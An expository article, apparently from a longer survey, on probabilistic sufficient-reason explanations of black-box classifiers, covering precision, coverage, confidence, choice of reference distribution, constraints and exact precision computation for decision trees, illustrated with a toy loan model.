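# Probabilistic guarantees for feature-subset explanations of black-box classifiers

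## What is a feature-subset explanation, and why attach a probability to it?

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as a loan applicant or a photograph, and returns a label. Many classifiers compute the label from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can find the reason for a particular label by reading through them. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply such reasons. One kind of reason, a feature-subset explanation, is a short list of the input's features, with the claim that their values were enough to fix the label whatever the other features might have been. For example, "The bank refused you because your income is under 30,000 and you have no guarantor" lists two features of the application and implies that changing the others would not have changed the decision.

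The strict version of the claim allows no exceptions, so the list often has to grow until it is no longer short. The probabilistic version lets the label change for a small share of the inputs that match the list, but someone then has to state how small that share is and how they know.

### Rules, reasons and precision

Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ the instance, which is the input whose label needs explaining. The instance has $d$ features, $S$ is a subset of them, and $x_S$ denotes the values of $x$ on $S$. Treating $f$ as a black box means submitting inputs and reading the labels it returns, without using any knowledge of how it works inside. A method that needs only these queries is attractive because it applies to neural networks and decision trees alike.

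Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, read a feature set as a rule: IF an input $z$ agrees with $x$ on every feature in $S$, THEN $f(z) = f(x)$. When the rule holds for every possible input, $S$ is a sufficient reason for the decision:

$$\text{for all } z:\quad z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(x).$$

Izza and colleagues call such a set a weak abductive explanation, and drop the "weak" if no proper subset of it would also do.

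A toy loan model makes this concrete. It has four yes/no features, Income, LowDebt, Job and History, and it approves an applicant exactly when

$$\text{Income} \wedge (\text{LowDebt} \vee \text{Job}).$$

History plays no part. Consider an applicant who has all four features and gets the loan. {Income, LowDebt} is a sufficient reason for the approval, and so is {Income, Job}. {Income} on its own is not, because an applicant with an income but neither low debt nor a job gets a refusal. Still, most applicants with an income do get approved, and it seems wasteful to throw {Income} out on the same terms as {History}. Precision is the number that tells them apart:

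$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\, f(z) = f(x) \;\big|\; z_S = x_S \,\big].$$

Here $D$ is the reference distribution, from which the inputs $z$ are drawn. The choice of $D$ matters a good deal and has its own section. For now $D$ is uniform, so each of the 16 possible applicants has the same weight and precision can be computed by counting. The precision error is one minus the precision. A set whose precision reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$ is called a probabilistic sufficient reason.

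Two more quantities go with precision. Size is simply $|S|$, the number of features in the list. Coverage is the probability that the rule applies at all, $\Pr_{z \sim D}[z_S = x_S]$. For the applicant with every feature present:

| Feature set $S$ | Matching applicants | Of these, approved | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ (no features) | 16 | 6 | 0.375 | 1 |
| {History} | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
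| {LowDebt} | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {Job} | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {Income} | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| {LowDebt, Job} | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {Income, History} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| {Income, LowDebt} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {Income, Job} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The empty set is a valid entry. Its precision is the approval rate, which any explanation worth giving should beat. The last row lists every feature, which always gives precision 1 because only $x$ itself matches. Adding History to {Income} halves the coverage without raising the precision.

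Adding a feature to an explanation can lower its precision, although this never happens for the applicant in the table. Consider a second applicant, who has Income and LowDebt but no job, and whom the model also approves. {Income} again has precision 0.75. If we add the fact that this person has no job, the matching applicants are the four with an income and no job, and the model approves only the two with low debt. Precision falls to 0.5. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) give the general reason in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*. Fixing or freeing a feature changes both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the ratio can rise or fall. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason, however, always gives another sufficient reason.

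This affects what "minimal" means. A qualifying set is subset-minimal if no proper subset of it also qualifies, and smallest if no qualifying set has fewer features. A subset-minimal set may not be smallest, even without exceptions. Suppose the model refuses an applicant who has no income, no job and high debt. The lack of income is a sufficient reason by itself. The lack of a job and the high debt are also a sufficient reason together, but neither is enough alone, so that set is subset-minimal but not smallest. For sufficient reasons, a set is subset-minimal if it stops qualifying whenever any single feature is removed. This test is unreliable for probabilistic reasons, because a set can fail when it loses any single feature and qualify again when it loses two.

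### Why exact reasons run long

A sufficient reason must guarantee the same label for every input that agrees with $x$ on the chosen features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one by starting from all the features of $x$ and trying to delete each in turn. At every step, an automated solver searches for an input that agrees with $x$ on the remaining features but gets a different label. If one exists, the feature stays, however bizarre that input is and however rarely anything like it would occur.

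Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that someone can often flip an image classifier's label by altering one small region, for instance by pasting in an adversarial patch (a pattern designed to mislead the classifier). A sufficient reason must leave no free region where such a patch would work, so it has to cover much of the image, even when the object that prompted the label is small.

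That is only an argument, but Izza and colleagues (2022) took measurements on simpler models. They used classifiers for which an explanation's precision can be computed exactly, with all inputs weighted equally. For a naive Bayes classifier (one that treats features as independent within each class) on the agaricus dataset, which has 23 features, exact explanations averaged 10.3 features. When they shortened only the explanations with more than seven features, using a threshold of 0.95, the average fell to 5.3 features, with an average precision of 96.6%. For a decision tree that detects spam, the smallest explanations averaged 7.4 features at precision 1, 3.7 at a threshold of 0.95 and 2.4 at 0.90.

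For other models, the explanations shrank only slightly. Over the same thresholds, explanations for a decision tree that recognises letters went from 8.2 features to 8.0 and then 7.7, and those for a decision diagram on a lending dataset went from 8.0 to 7.8 to 7.2. Giving up certainty can therefore halve the length of an explanation or barely change it, depending on the classifier. It helps when a few unusual inputs were forcing most of the features to stay in the explanation.

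Papers in this field usually draw on psychology to decide how short an explanation should be. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) cite a limit of about seven items on short-term memory and a lower limit of four or five on variables that interact. Izza and colleagues take "seven plus or minus two" as the cognitive limit and set their target lengths at nine, seven and four features.

The larger number comes from Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Later work on working memory gives a lower estimate. *The Magical Mystery Four*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, puts the central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults, and separates this store from the ability to repeat information back, which varies with the task. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how well people handle interacting variables in *How many variables can humans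 process?* (2005). Participants had to interpret statistical interactions shown as graphs. Speed and accuracy dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. All 30 participants were academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so they were used to hard problems.

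None of these studies tested explanations of classifiers, and they support a limit on $|S|$ less strongly than the citations make it seem. Halford's group chose interactions because people cannot easily split them into smaller tasks. A reader can split an IF-THEN rule by checking "income, yes; low debt, yes" one condition at a time, and could patiently check nine conditions this way. The limit of four matters more when the reader wants to grasp how the features work together, which is closer to what "understanding the decision" ought to mean.

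Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, add that the burden depends on how many values each feature can take. With $c$ values per feature, $k$ features have $c^k$ configurations, which is 16 for four yes/no features and 625 for four features with five values each. This count matters less to the reader of a single rule, who sees only one configuration, than to someone who wants to know what the model does across all of them. Four to seven features is therefore a sensible convention, but not a measured threshold for rules of this kind.

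### Fix the size or fix the precision

Once the rule may have exceptions, using fewer features tends to make it less precise. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a "rate-distortion" trade-off, a term from data compression, where a smaller file means a less faithful copy. Anyone asking for an explanation has to fix either its size or its precision and accept whatever results for the other.

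Koriche and Bounia fix a size limit $k$ and ask for the best precision within it:

$$\max_{|S| \le k} \; \mathrm{prec}(S).$$

A small $k$ keeps the explanation short, but the explanation may be unreliable. In the loan model, the best explanation with $k = 1$ is {Income}, which has precision 0.75, so the rule is wrong for one in four matching applicants. With $k = 2$, {Income, LowDebt} and {Income, Job} both have precision 1.

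The other way is to fix the threshold $\tau$ and ask for the fewest features that reach it:

$$\min \; |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{prec}(S) \ge \tau.$$

The loan model needs two features at $\tau = 0.95$, one at $\tau = 0.7$, and none at any $\tau$ up to 0.375. The problem always has a solution because the full list of features qualifies, but the solution may be far too long to use. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which posed the problem this way, notes that a perfectly precise rule is trivial to get and useless if only the example itself satisfies it.

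Both problems contain the same yes/no question: is there a set of at most $k$ features with precision at least $\tau$? Anyone who could answer that quickly could try $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, and the first "yes" would be the smallest size for that $\tau$. (For most kinds of classifier nobody can answer it quickly, as a later section explains.)

Another variant selects rules by coverage instead of size. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for the rule that applies to the largest share of inputs among those that are precise enough. When all features are yes/no and $D$ is uniform, each added feature halves the coverage, so the rule with the most coverage is also the shortest. Under other distributions the two can differ. Suppose that the features are independent, nine in ten applicants have a job, and each of the other features holds for half of the applicants. {Income, Job} and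 {Income, LowDebt} both have two features and precision 1, but the first has coverage 0.45 and the second only 0.25, so a bank that wanted one rule to apply to as many customers as possible would choose {Income, Job}.

### Precision is not confidence

With 16 possible applicants anyone can count. With 50 yes/no features there are about $10^{15}$ inputs, and someone who has only black-box access must estimate precision from a sample of queries. At that point a second probability enters, and readers easily take it for the first. The 2018 anchors paper has both in one line:

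$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(S) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The quantity inside the brackets is precision, which is fixed by $f$, $x$, $S$ and $D$. The outer probability is confidence, and it ranges over the random inputs that the algorithm draws, not over loan applicants. If the procedure ran many times on fresh samples, the claim "this set has precision at least $\tau$" would be false in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the runs.

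Suppose an auditor suspects that {Income} is enough, draws five random applicants who have an income, and asks the model about each. The model approves each one with probability 0.75, so it approves all five with probability $0.75^5 \approx 0.24$. Nearly a quarter of such audits would therefore wrongly report a rule without exceptions. With 20 queries, the chance that the model approves everyone is about 0.3%. More queries make this mistake much less likely, but the rule's precision remains 0.75.

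So high confidence can go with low precision. In the table above, the precision of {Income} is only 0.75, but we know it with certainty because it comes from a full count. Conversely, a rule may have no exceptions, but an auditor who has seen only three inputs can have little confidence in that. A phrase like "a 95% explanation" is ambiguous unless it's clear whether 95% is the precision or the confidence.

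A third quantity, the tolerance $\epsilon$, often appears alongside these. It is the largest gap the guarantee allows, either between an estimate and the true value or between the returned explanation and the best possible one. For example, Koriche and Bounia prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, their algorithm returns a set whose score is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum for its size. Their score is precision averaged over all instances, so the explanation is global. Computer scientists call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to $\delta$ and "approximately" to $\epsilon$.

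### Where the idea came from, and its several names

Two lines of work led to the probabilistic rule. One began in 2016, when Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tried to fix a weakness in their earlier method, LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the instance. A reader of a LIME explanation cannot tell which other inputs it applies to. An IF-THEN rule makes this clear, because it applies whenever its conditions hold. One of their rules, for a model that predicts salaries, was that the model almost always labels people with no education beyond high school "50,000 dollars or less". They called such rules anchors. Their 2016 paper first introduces precision and coverage as how accurately and how often a person can predict the model, and then gives formulas for them. Their 2018 paper added the explicit confidence statement and the search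 for maximum coverage.

Meanwhile, logicians were working on rules without exceptions. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces formal explainability to two independent teams, including his own, that sought a rigorous alternative to methods like LIME and anchors. They object that a heuristic explanation may fit an approved application and a declined one equally well, and so explain neither. Taken literally, this objection also applies to every probabilistic sufficient reason with precision below 1. For example, {Income} fits six approved applicants and two declined ones. Formal researchers nevertheless took up probabilistic explanations because their exact ones were too long, but they still wanted the precision to be computed exactly, not estimated from a sample.

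Wäldchen and colleagues connected the two lines of research in their 2021 article, using a definition from their 2019 preprint. They call a set of variables $\delta$-relevant if holding it fixed while the others vary uniformly at random preserves the output with probability at least $\delta$. When $\delta = 1$, the set is a sufficient reason. Anchors that fix a set of features fit the same definition, except that the distribution is local to the instance instead of uniform. Izza and colleagues took up this connection in 2021 and renamed the sets "probabilistic abductive explanations" in 2022.

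The result is one quantity with several names:

| Source | Name for a probabilistic sufficient reason | Name for precision | Symbol for the threshold $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | anchor | precision | $1 - \epsilon$ |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | anchor | precision | $\tau$ |
| Wäldchen and colleagues, 2021 | $\delta$-relevant set | none of its own | $\delta$ |
| Izza and colleagues, 2022 | weak probabilistic abductive explanation (weak PAXp) | precision | $\delta$ |
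| Koriche and colleagues, 2026 | $\tau$-relevant probabilistic explanation | relevance; its complement is the relevance error | $\tau$ |
| Koriche and Bounia, 2026 | $\tau$-relevant local explanation | local relevance | $\tau$ |

The letter $\delta$ has two meanings in this literature. Wäldchen and Izza use it for the precision that an explanation must reach, so a strict value is 0.95. In the anchors paper, and in statistics generally, it is the probability that the sample is misleading, so a strict value is 0.05.

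## Which inputs does the probability range over?

Precision is defined only relative to a reference distribution $D$, and changing $D$ can change the precision even when the model, the applicant and the explanation stay the same. In the loan model, the precision of {Income} is the share of applicants with an income who also have low debt or a job. With equal weight on all inputs, it was 0.75. If low debt and a job are each present with probability 0.2, independently of everything else, it is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If they always occur together, and half of the applicants with an income have both, it is 0.5.

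Sufficient reasons avoid this problem because no matching input gets a different label, so their precision is 1 under every $D$. A set with precision 1 is guaranteed to be a sufficient reason only if $D$ has full support, meaning every possible input has positive probability. Otherwise, the set may have exceptions that don't lower its precision because they have probability zero under $D$.

Much of the formal work fixed $D$ as the uniform distribution. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, extended the definition of precision error to any $D$, partly so that one could measure it close to the instance. The main options differ in what someone has to supply and in how they treat dependence between features:

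| Reference distribution | What someone must supply | Dependence between features |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The possible values of each feature | Ignores it |
| Product of marginals | How common each value is | Ignores it |
| Neighbourhood of $x$ | How fast probability falls with distance | Ignores it, in the version described below |
| Anchors' perturbations of tables | A dataset | Keeps it among the free features, breaks it between them and $S$ |
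| Uniform over allowed inputs | Constraints between features | Keeps what the constraints state |
| Learned joint distribution | A dataset and a type of density model | Keeps what the model has captured |

### Uniform and product distributions

The uniform distribution needs no data, but it treats features as independent and all values of a feature as equally common, which is rarely true of people or photographs. It also makes precision depend on the encoding. A feature with six values, such as a person's family relationship, often enters a model as six yes/no features. These have 64 combinations, and a uniform $D$ over them would put about nine tenths of its weight on the 58 that describe somebody with no relationship at all or with several at once.

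A product distribution corrects the frequencies but still assumes independence. For yes/no features, let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is present. Then

$$D(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i^{z_i} (1-p_i)^{1-z_i}.$$

Under this $D$, the values on $S$ carry no information about the other features, so one can sample a matching input by fixing $x_S$ and drawing every other feature separately. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) words its general definition similarly, fixing the features in $S$ and sampling the rest from $D$. When features depend on one another, that wording has two readings, which can give very different results. One can draw the remaining features from inputs that agree with $x$ on $S$, as the formula for precision requires, or draw them without regard to $x_S$ and then combine them with it.

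Independence also makes subset-minimality easier to check for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that, for these models, removing each feature on its own is a reliable test after all under any product distribution.

In the loan model, if LowDebt and Job always coincide and half of the applicants have both, each feature is present half the time, as under the uniform distribution. A product distribution built from those frequencies treats the two features as independent, so it gives {Income} a precision of 0.75, although the true figure is 0.5.

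### Inputs near the instance

Someone who wants to explain one decision may not care about inputs that look nothing like $x$. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, use a distribution that decays exponentially with distance:

$$D(z) \propto e^{-\sigma\, h(z,x)},$$

where $h(z,x)$ is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which $z$ and $x$ differ. The user picks $\sigma$ to say how local the explanation should be, and $\sigma = 0$ gives the uniform distribution. LIME also favours samples near $x$, but it does so with a heuristic weight in the sum that it minimises. Koriche and colleagues make the decay part of the probability law itself, so the error has an exact definition and they can prove bounds on it.

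Under this formula, each free feature differs from $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{\sigma})$, independently of the others, so the formula defines a product distribution centred on the instance. With $\sigma = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, this probability is 0.2. For the applicant who has all four features, {Income} fails only if low debt and job both flip, so its precision rises from 0.75 to $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$.

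Some of that gain occurs even with no features fixed, since the precision of the empty explanation rises from 0.375 to $0.8 \times 0.96 \approx 0.77$. As $\sigma$ grows, every feature set approaches precision 1, because nearly all the samples are copies of $x$. A high precision in a tight neighbourhood therefore means little unless compared with the precision of the empty set.

Using a neighbourhood also makes precision specific to the applicant. The second applicant in the earlier example has an income and low debt but no job. At the same $\sigma$, the precision of {Income} for this person is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.84$. Both applicants would receive the rule "you have an income, so the model approves you", but with different precisions. Coverage becomes the share of imagined neighbours that satisfy the rule, so a bank can't read it as a share of its customers.

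A fixed $\sigma$ does not guarantee that samples are close to $x$ either. With 100 free features and $\sigma = \ln 4$, a typical sample differs from $x$ in 20 of them.

### How Anchors perturbs text, tables and images

Ribeiro and colleagues define $D$ by a procedure for altering the instance, which differs for each kind of data. In text, the features are the words. The procedure keeps the words in $S$ and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The new sentences are supposed to be coherent. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor {not, bad} means that the model nearly always predicts a positive sentiment for variants generated this way that keep those two words.

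The samples are only relatively coherent, however. In one example, a model answers questions about a photograph of a dog. The anchor for "What animal is featured in this picture?" is the single word "What", and the samples used to evaluate it include "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", to which the model also answers "dog". Nobody would ask that question, but the result shows how little the model's answer depends on the rest of the sentence.

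For images, the procedure cuts the picture into patches, keeps the patches in $S$ and lays another image over the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call this distribution "quite unrealistic", but it reveals that the network confidently classifies pictures as a beagle even when the dog has no legs, is underwater or has a human body. In their section on limitations, they add that these perturbations do not allow comparisons between explanations of different images, and that finding realistic distributions remains a challenge in some domains.

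For tabular data, the procedure fixes the features in $S$ and samples "the rest of the row as a whole" from a validation dataset. Because these values come from a single real row, they keep the dependence among the free features. In the population where low debt and a job always coincide, the procedure correctly gives {Income} a precision of 0.5. But if the sampled row belongs to a person who doesn't match $x$ on $S$, the dependence between $S$ and the free features is lost. A sample with "husband" fixed can then take its other values from a woman who has never married.

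Two invented populations show how this affects precision. In both, half of the applicants have an income, half have a job, and half have low debt, with debt independent of income and job.

- In the first population, the people with an income are exactly the people with a job. Everyone with an income gets the loan, so {Income} has precision 1.
- In the second, the people with an income are exactly those without a job, as might happen if all the incomes were pensions. An applicant with an income now needs low debt, so {Income} has precision 0.5.

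Setting "Income = yes" in random rows gives an estimated precision of 0.75 in both cases, because half of the rows list a job and half of the others list low debt, regardless of the original income values. The method can therefore understate or overstate precision, and more sampling would not correct the error.

How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors with a precision threshold of 0.95 on held-out rows from three tabular datasets, using three classifiers for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and exceeded 95% in seven of the nine combinations. For these tables, the perturbed rows were a tolerable substitute for real ones, although some individual anchors may have done much worse than the averages.

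### Learning the distribution from data

A more direct remedy is to model how the features vary together and draw the free features from that model given $x_S$. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) do this in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a joint distribution. They learn its structure and parameters from data. For any partial input, such a circuit can compute the exact probability in time proportional to the circuit's size and quickly generate matching complete inputs.

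They call precision the "same-decision probability", but they do not maximise it. One reason is cost: computing it exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models. The other is that precision ignores how sure the classifier is, so a score just above the decision threshold counts as much as a score of 0.99. They maximise the average score instead. If $g(z)$ is the classifier's score and $f$ gives the positive label whenever $g(z) \ge T$, the expected prediction of a set and the problem to solve are

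$$\mathrm{EP}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[g(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big], \qquad \max_{|S| \le k} \mathrm{EP}(S).$$

Among sets that tie for the maximum, they prefer the one with the highest probability, which is the one with the greatest coverage.

The average score puts a floor under precision. Matching inputs with the wrong label score less than $T$, and the others score at most some upper bound $U(S)$, so $\mathrm{EP}(S)$ is at most $T(1-\mathrm{prec}(S)) + U(S)\,\mathrm{prec}(S)$. When the average score is above the threshold, rearranging gives

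$$\mathrm{prec}(S) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{EP}(S) - T}{U(S) - T}.$$

With $T = 0.5$ and $U(S) = 1$, an expected prediction of 0.9 guarantees a precision of at least 0.8. Guaranteeing a precision of at least 0.95 requires an expected prediction of 0.975.

The two measures can still rank explanations differently. Suppose every input matching one set scores 0.6, while 90% of the inputs matching another set score 1 and the rest score 0. The first set has precision 1 and an expected prediction of 0.6, and the second has 0.9 for both. Wang and colleagues would choose the second. That is reasonable for a doctor who cares about the odds of cancer, but someone who wants to know whether the decision would stand should choose the first.

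The beam search starts from the empty set. At each step it extends every candidate by one feature in all possible ways and keeps the $b$ best extensions, breaking ties by probability. After $k$ steps it returns the best set found. It may miss the optimum, but it needs only about $dkb$ evaluations. The classifiers in the experiments are decision forests, and each evaluation uses their tree structure, rather than black-box queries, to compute the expected log-odds exactly. The algorithm uses log-odds because the expected probability has no such shortcut for forests.

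One experiment asked a forest to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in the MNIST dataset. Wang and colleagues explained 50 test images with their own method and with Anchors, whose precision threshold they set at 0.95. They then estimated each explanation's precision from 10,000 images that the circuit generated to match it:

| Explanation | Average precision under the circuit |
|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.66 |
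| Wang and colleagues, same size as the anchor | 0.86 |
| Wang and colleagues, 10 pixels | 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues, 20 pixels | 1.00 |

They conclude that Anchors is overconfident, but some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.66 must come from the change of $D$. Anchors had aimed for 0.95 precision under its own perturbations, while the test measured its precision under the circuit, the distribution that the competing method had optimised for. Some of the gap may also be plain error. Either way, the figure was wrong for a reader who took "95%" to apply to realistic digits. The circuit only approximates real handwriting, and the test did not check precision against real images.

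The advantage disappeared on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Anchors reached a precision of 0.98 with two features on average, and the new method reached 0.97 with about as many. Wang and colleagues also cut Adult to 11 features to find the smallest sufficient reasons by brute force. These exact explanations needed 4.3 features on average (39%), while two features (18%) were enough for an average precision of 0.95.

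### Ruling out impossible inputs

If the main concern is inputs that cannot exist, one can avoid the considerable work of learning a whole distribution by listing the rules that every real input obeys and ignoring any input that breaks them. *Hard to Explain* (2024) expresses this with an indicator that marks each input as in or out of distribution. A sufficient reason then has to hold only for the inputs marked "in". If every input is marked "in", this is the same as the ordinary definition.

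Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show why this shortens explanations. They use a simplified model for Adult that applies these rules in order:

1. Predict low income for people who dropped out of school.
2. Otherwise, predict low income for people in service jobs.
3. Otherwise, predict high income for people who are married and whose relationship is "husband".
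4. Otherwise, predict high income for people who are married and whose relationship is "wife".
5. Predict low income for everyone else.

For a married salesman with a high-school education, the only subset-minimal sufficient reason has four features: education, occupation, marital status and relationship. Marital status is included because the model would label an unmarried husband as a low earner. Adding the constraint that every husband is married rules out that counterexample, so three features are enough.

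A sufficient reason fails only if some matching input has a different label, and a constraint can remove such inputs but not add them. Yu and colleagues prove that every subset-minimal sufficient reason therefore contains one that is subset-minimal under the constraints.

This does not carry over to precision below 1, because a constraint can remove matching inputs that had the same label. Under the uniform distribution, {Income} has precision 0.75 for the applicant with low debt and no job. If nobody with an income can have a job, only inputs whose label depends on low debt remain, and the precision falls to 0.5.

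Yu and colleagues extract the constraints automatically as IF-THEN rules with no exceptions in the training data. On held-out data, the rules were about 99% accurate on average. But with rule length limited to five, they found nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so the share of real people who break at least one rule could be well above 1%. An explanation that is exact under the constraints is not guaranteed to hold for those people.

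The same paper checked how often anchors are true sufficient reasons, a stricter standard than Anchors aims for. For decision lists, 24% of anchors met this standard when every input counted, and 74% met it when only inputs that obeyed the rules counted. For boosted trees, the figure rose from 14% to 73%. The explanations were the same in both tests, so most of the failures in the first test were due to inputs that the rules exclude.

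Users can also write the constraints themselves. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a variant of LIME that samples almost uniformly from the inputs a logical formula allows. CLIME returns feature weights instead of a sufficient set, but its results show that the choice of inputs affects which features appear in an explanation. On data from a bank's marketing calls, the five most important features for one client without constraints included three about earlier contact with the bank: the number of contacts, the days since the last one and its outcome. The constraints require all three to agree about whether there was any earlier contact. With the constraints applied, only the days since the last contact stayed in the top five, and details of the current campaign and of personal loans replaced the other two.

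### The same explainers in two populations

Realistic inputs can still come from different populations, and an explanation that works for one may not work for another. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be fine in North America but isn't in Australia. They define "local sufficiency", which for anchors is exactly precision, over the distribution on which people will use the system.

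They tested the effect by splitting Adult into two populations. Each person who earned 50,000 dollars or less went into the first with probability 0.75, and each person who earned more went into it with probability 0.25. Everyone else went into the second. They then compared Anchors, LIME, counterfactual explanations (which point to a similar input with a different label) and SHAP (which gives each feature a number for its contribution). Anchors scored highest in the first population, with 0.934, and SHAP scored highest in the second, with 0.885.

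These scores measure consistency, which is whether inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same label. Precision instead counts every input that satisfies the rule, whatever explanation that input would itself receive. The split also made one population easier than the other. About three quarters of the people in Adult are in the lower income group, so the first population is roughly 90% low earners and the second is close to half and half. Two people picked at random have the same income label about 82% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second. If the classifier's labels follow roughly the same proportions, an explainer starts from a much higher baseline in the first population.

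The experiment therefore doesn't prove that Anchors suits low earners. It does show that a ranking of explainers on one population may not hold on another, and the same goes for the precision of a single rule. (A later section gives a bound on how far precision can move when the population shifts, and another deals with estimates from a fixed dataset.)

### All possible inputs, or the ones that occur?

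One reason to restrict the probability to realistic inputs is that a classifier's accuracy on test data doesn't measure how well it handles inputs from a different distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that we may not care what a model does with an improbable or impossible input. They also note that adversarial methods can fool explainers that rely on perturbations. If synthetic inputs look different from real ones, the owner of a biased model can program it to detect the synthetic ones and return unbiased outputs for them. Most people who receive an explanation also want to know about real cases. If a bank tells a customer that "95% of applicants like you get the same decision", that figure should describe real applicants.

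However, a dataset covers very little of a model's possible behavior. A table with 50,000 rows and 50 yes/no features contains fewer than one in ten billion of the possible inputs. In their work on explanations of whole models, Koriche and Bounia argue that a feature set fitted to such sparse data may miss the true logic of $f$, especially where features interact. They therefore use product distributions with full support. Unusual inputs also occur in practice, by accident or because someone made them deliberately.

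I find the strongest argument for looking beyond realistic inputs in a result about constraints.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that a feature the model never reads can become a sufficient reason. The loan model ignores History, but suppose that, among real applicants, only people with both an income and a job have a long credit history. Then everyone with a long history gets the loan, so {History} has precision 1.

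There can be many such explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that uses only one feature, and a constraint that makes this feature present exactly when enough of the others are. With 11 features, an input that has all of them gets 252 extra subset-minimal explanations, each made up of five features that the classifier doesn't use.

Their remedy is to discard an explanation if another one covers all the same allowed inputs and more. This removes {History}, because {Income, Job} also covers the people who have an income and a job but no long history. The remedy fails when two features always coincide, because both then cover the same inputs. Only a query on an input that never occurs can then show which of the two the model uses.

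The choice of $D$ therefore depends on what the reader plans to do with the explanation. A loan officer who wants to predict the model's decisions on next month's applicants can use {History}, as long as those applicants resemble past applicants. But a refused applicant who spends three years building up a credit history and still has no income will be refused again.

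## How is precision computed when the model and the distribution are known?

Once $D$ is chosen, precision has a definite value, and for some models a program can compute it exactly. As Koriche and colleagues point out, this usually requires knowledge of the model's internal structure, so someone with only black-box access can't do it. But exact precision, where it is available, can be used to test a black-box method by running the method on the same model and comparing its estimate with the exact value.

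The exact methods avoid checking every input by using the model's structure to handle large groups of inputs at once.

### Decision trees

A decision tree asks about one feature at a time and follows the branch for each answer until it reaches a label. The loan model fits into a tree with four paths:

1. No income: refuse.
2. Income and low debt: approve.
3. Income, high debt and a job: approve.
4. Income, high debt and no job: refuse.

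Every applicant follows exactly one path, so the probabilities of the paths can simply be added up without counting anyone twice. To get the precision of $S$, add the probabilities of the matching inputs on every path that ends in the label $f(x)$, then divide by the coverage:

$$\mathrm{prec}(S) = \frac{\sum_{P\,:\,\text{label}(P)=f(x)} \Pr[\,z \text{ follows } P \text{ and } z_S = x_S\,]}{\Pr[\,z_S = x_S\,]}.$$

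Under a product distribution, each term in the sum is a product with one factor per feature. For a feature in $S$, the factor is the probability of its value in $x$, or zero if the path requires a different value. For a free feature, the factor is the total probability of the values the path allows, which is 1 if the path never tests that feature.

Suppose that 80% of applicants have an income, 40% have low debt and 70% have a job, all independently. For the applicant who has every feature, the sums for {Income} and {Job} are:

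| Path | Label | $S$ = {Income} | $S$ = {Job} |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income | refuse | 0 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Income, low debt | approve | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224 |
| Income, high debt, job | approve | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336 |
| Income, high debt, no job | refuse | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144 | 0 |
| Coverage (all four paths) | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Precision | | 0.656 / 0.8 = 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8 |

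The amount of computation grows with the number of paths and features, not with the number of possible inputs. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives the calculation for the uniform distribution, where the probabilities can be computed by counting inputs. Its example tree has three features and 32 possible inputs. Fixing the third feature leaves 16 inputs, and the three paths with the right label cover 3, 3 and 9 of them, so the precision is 15/16.

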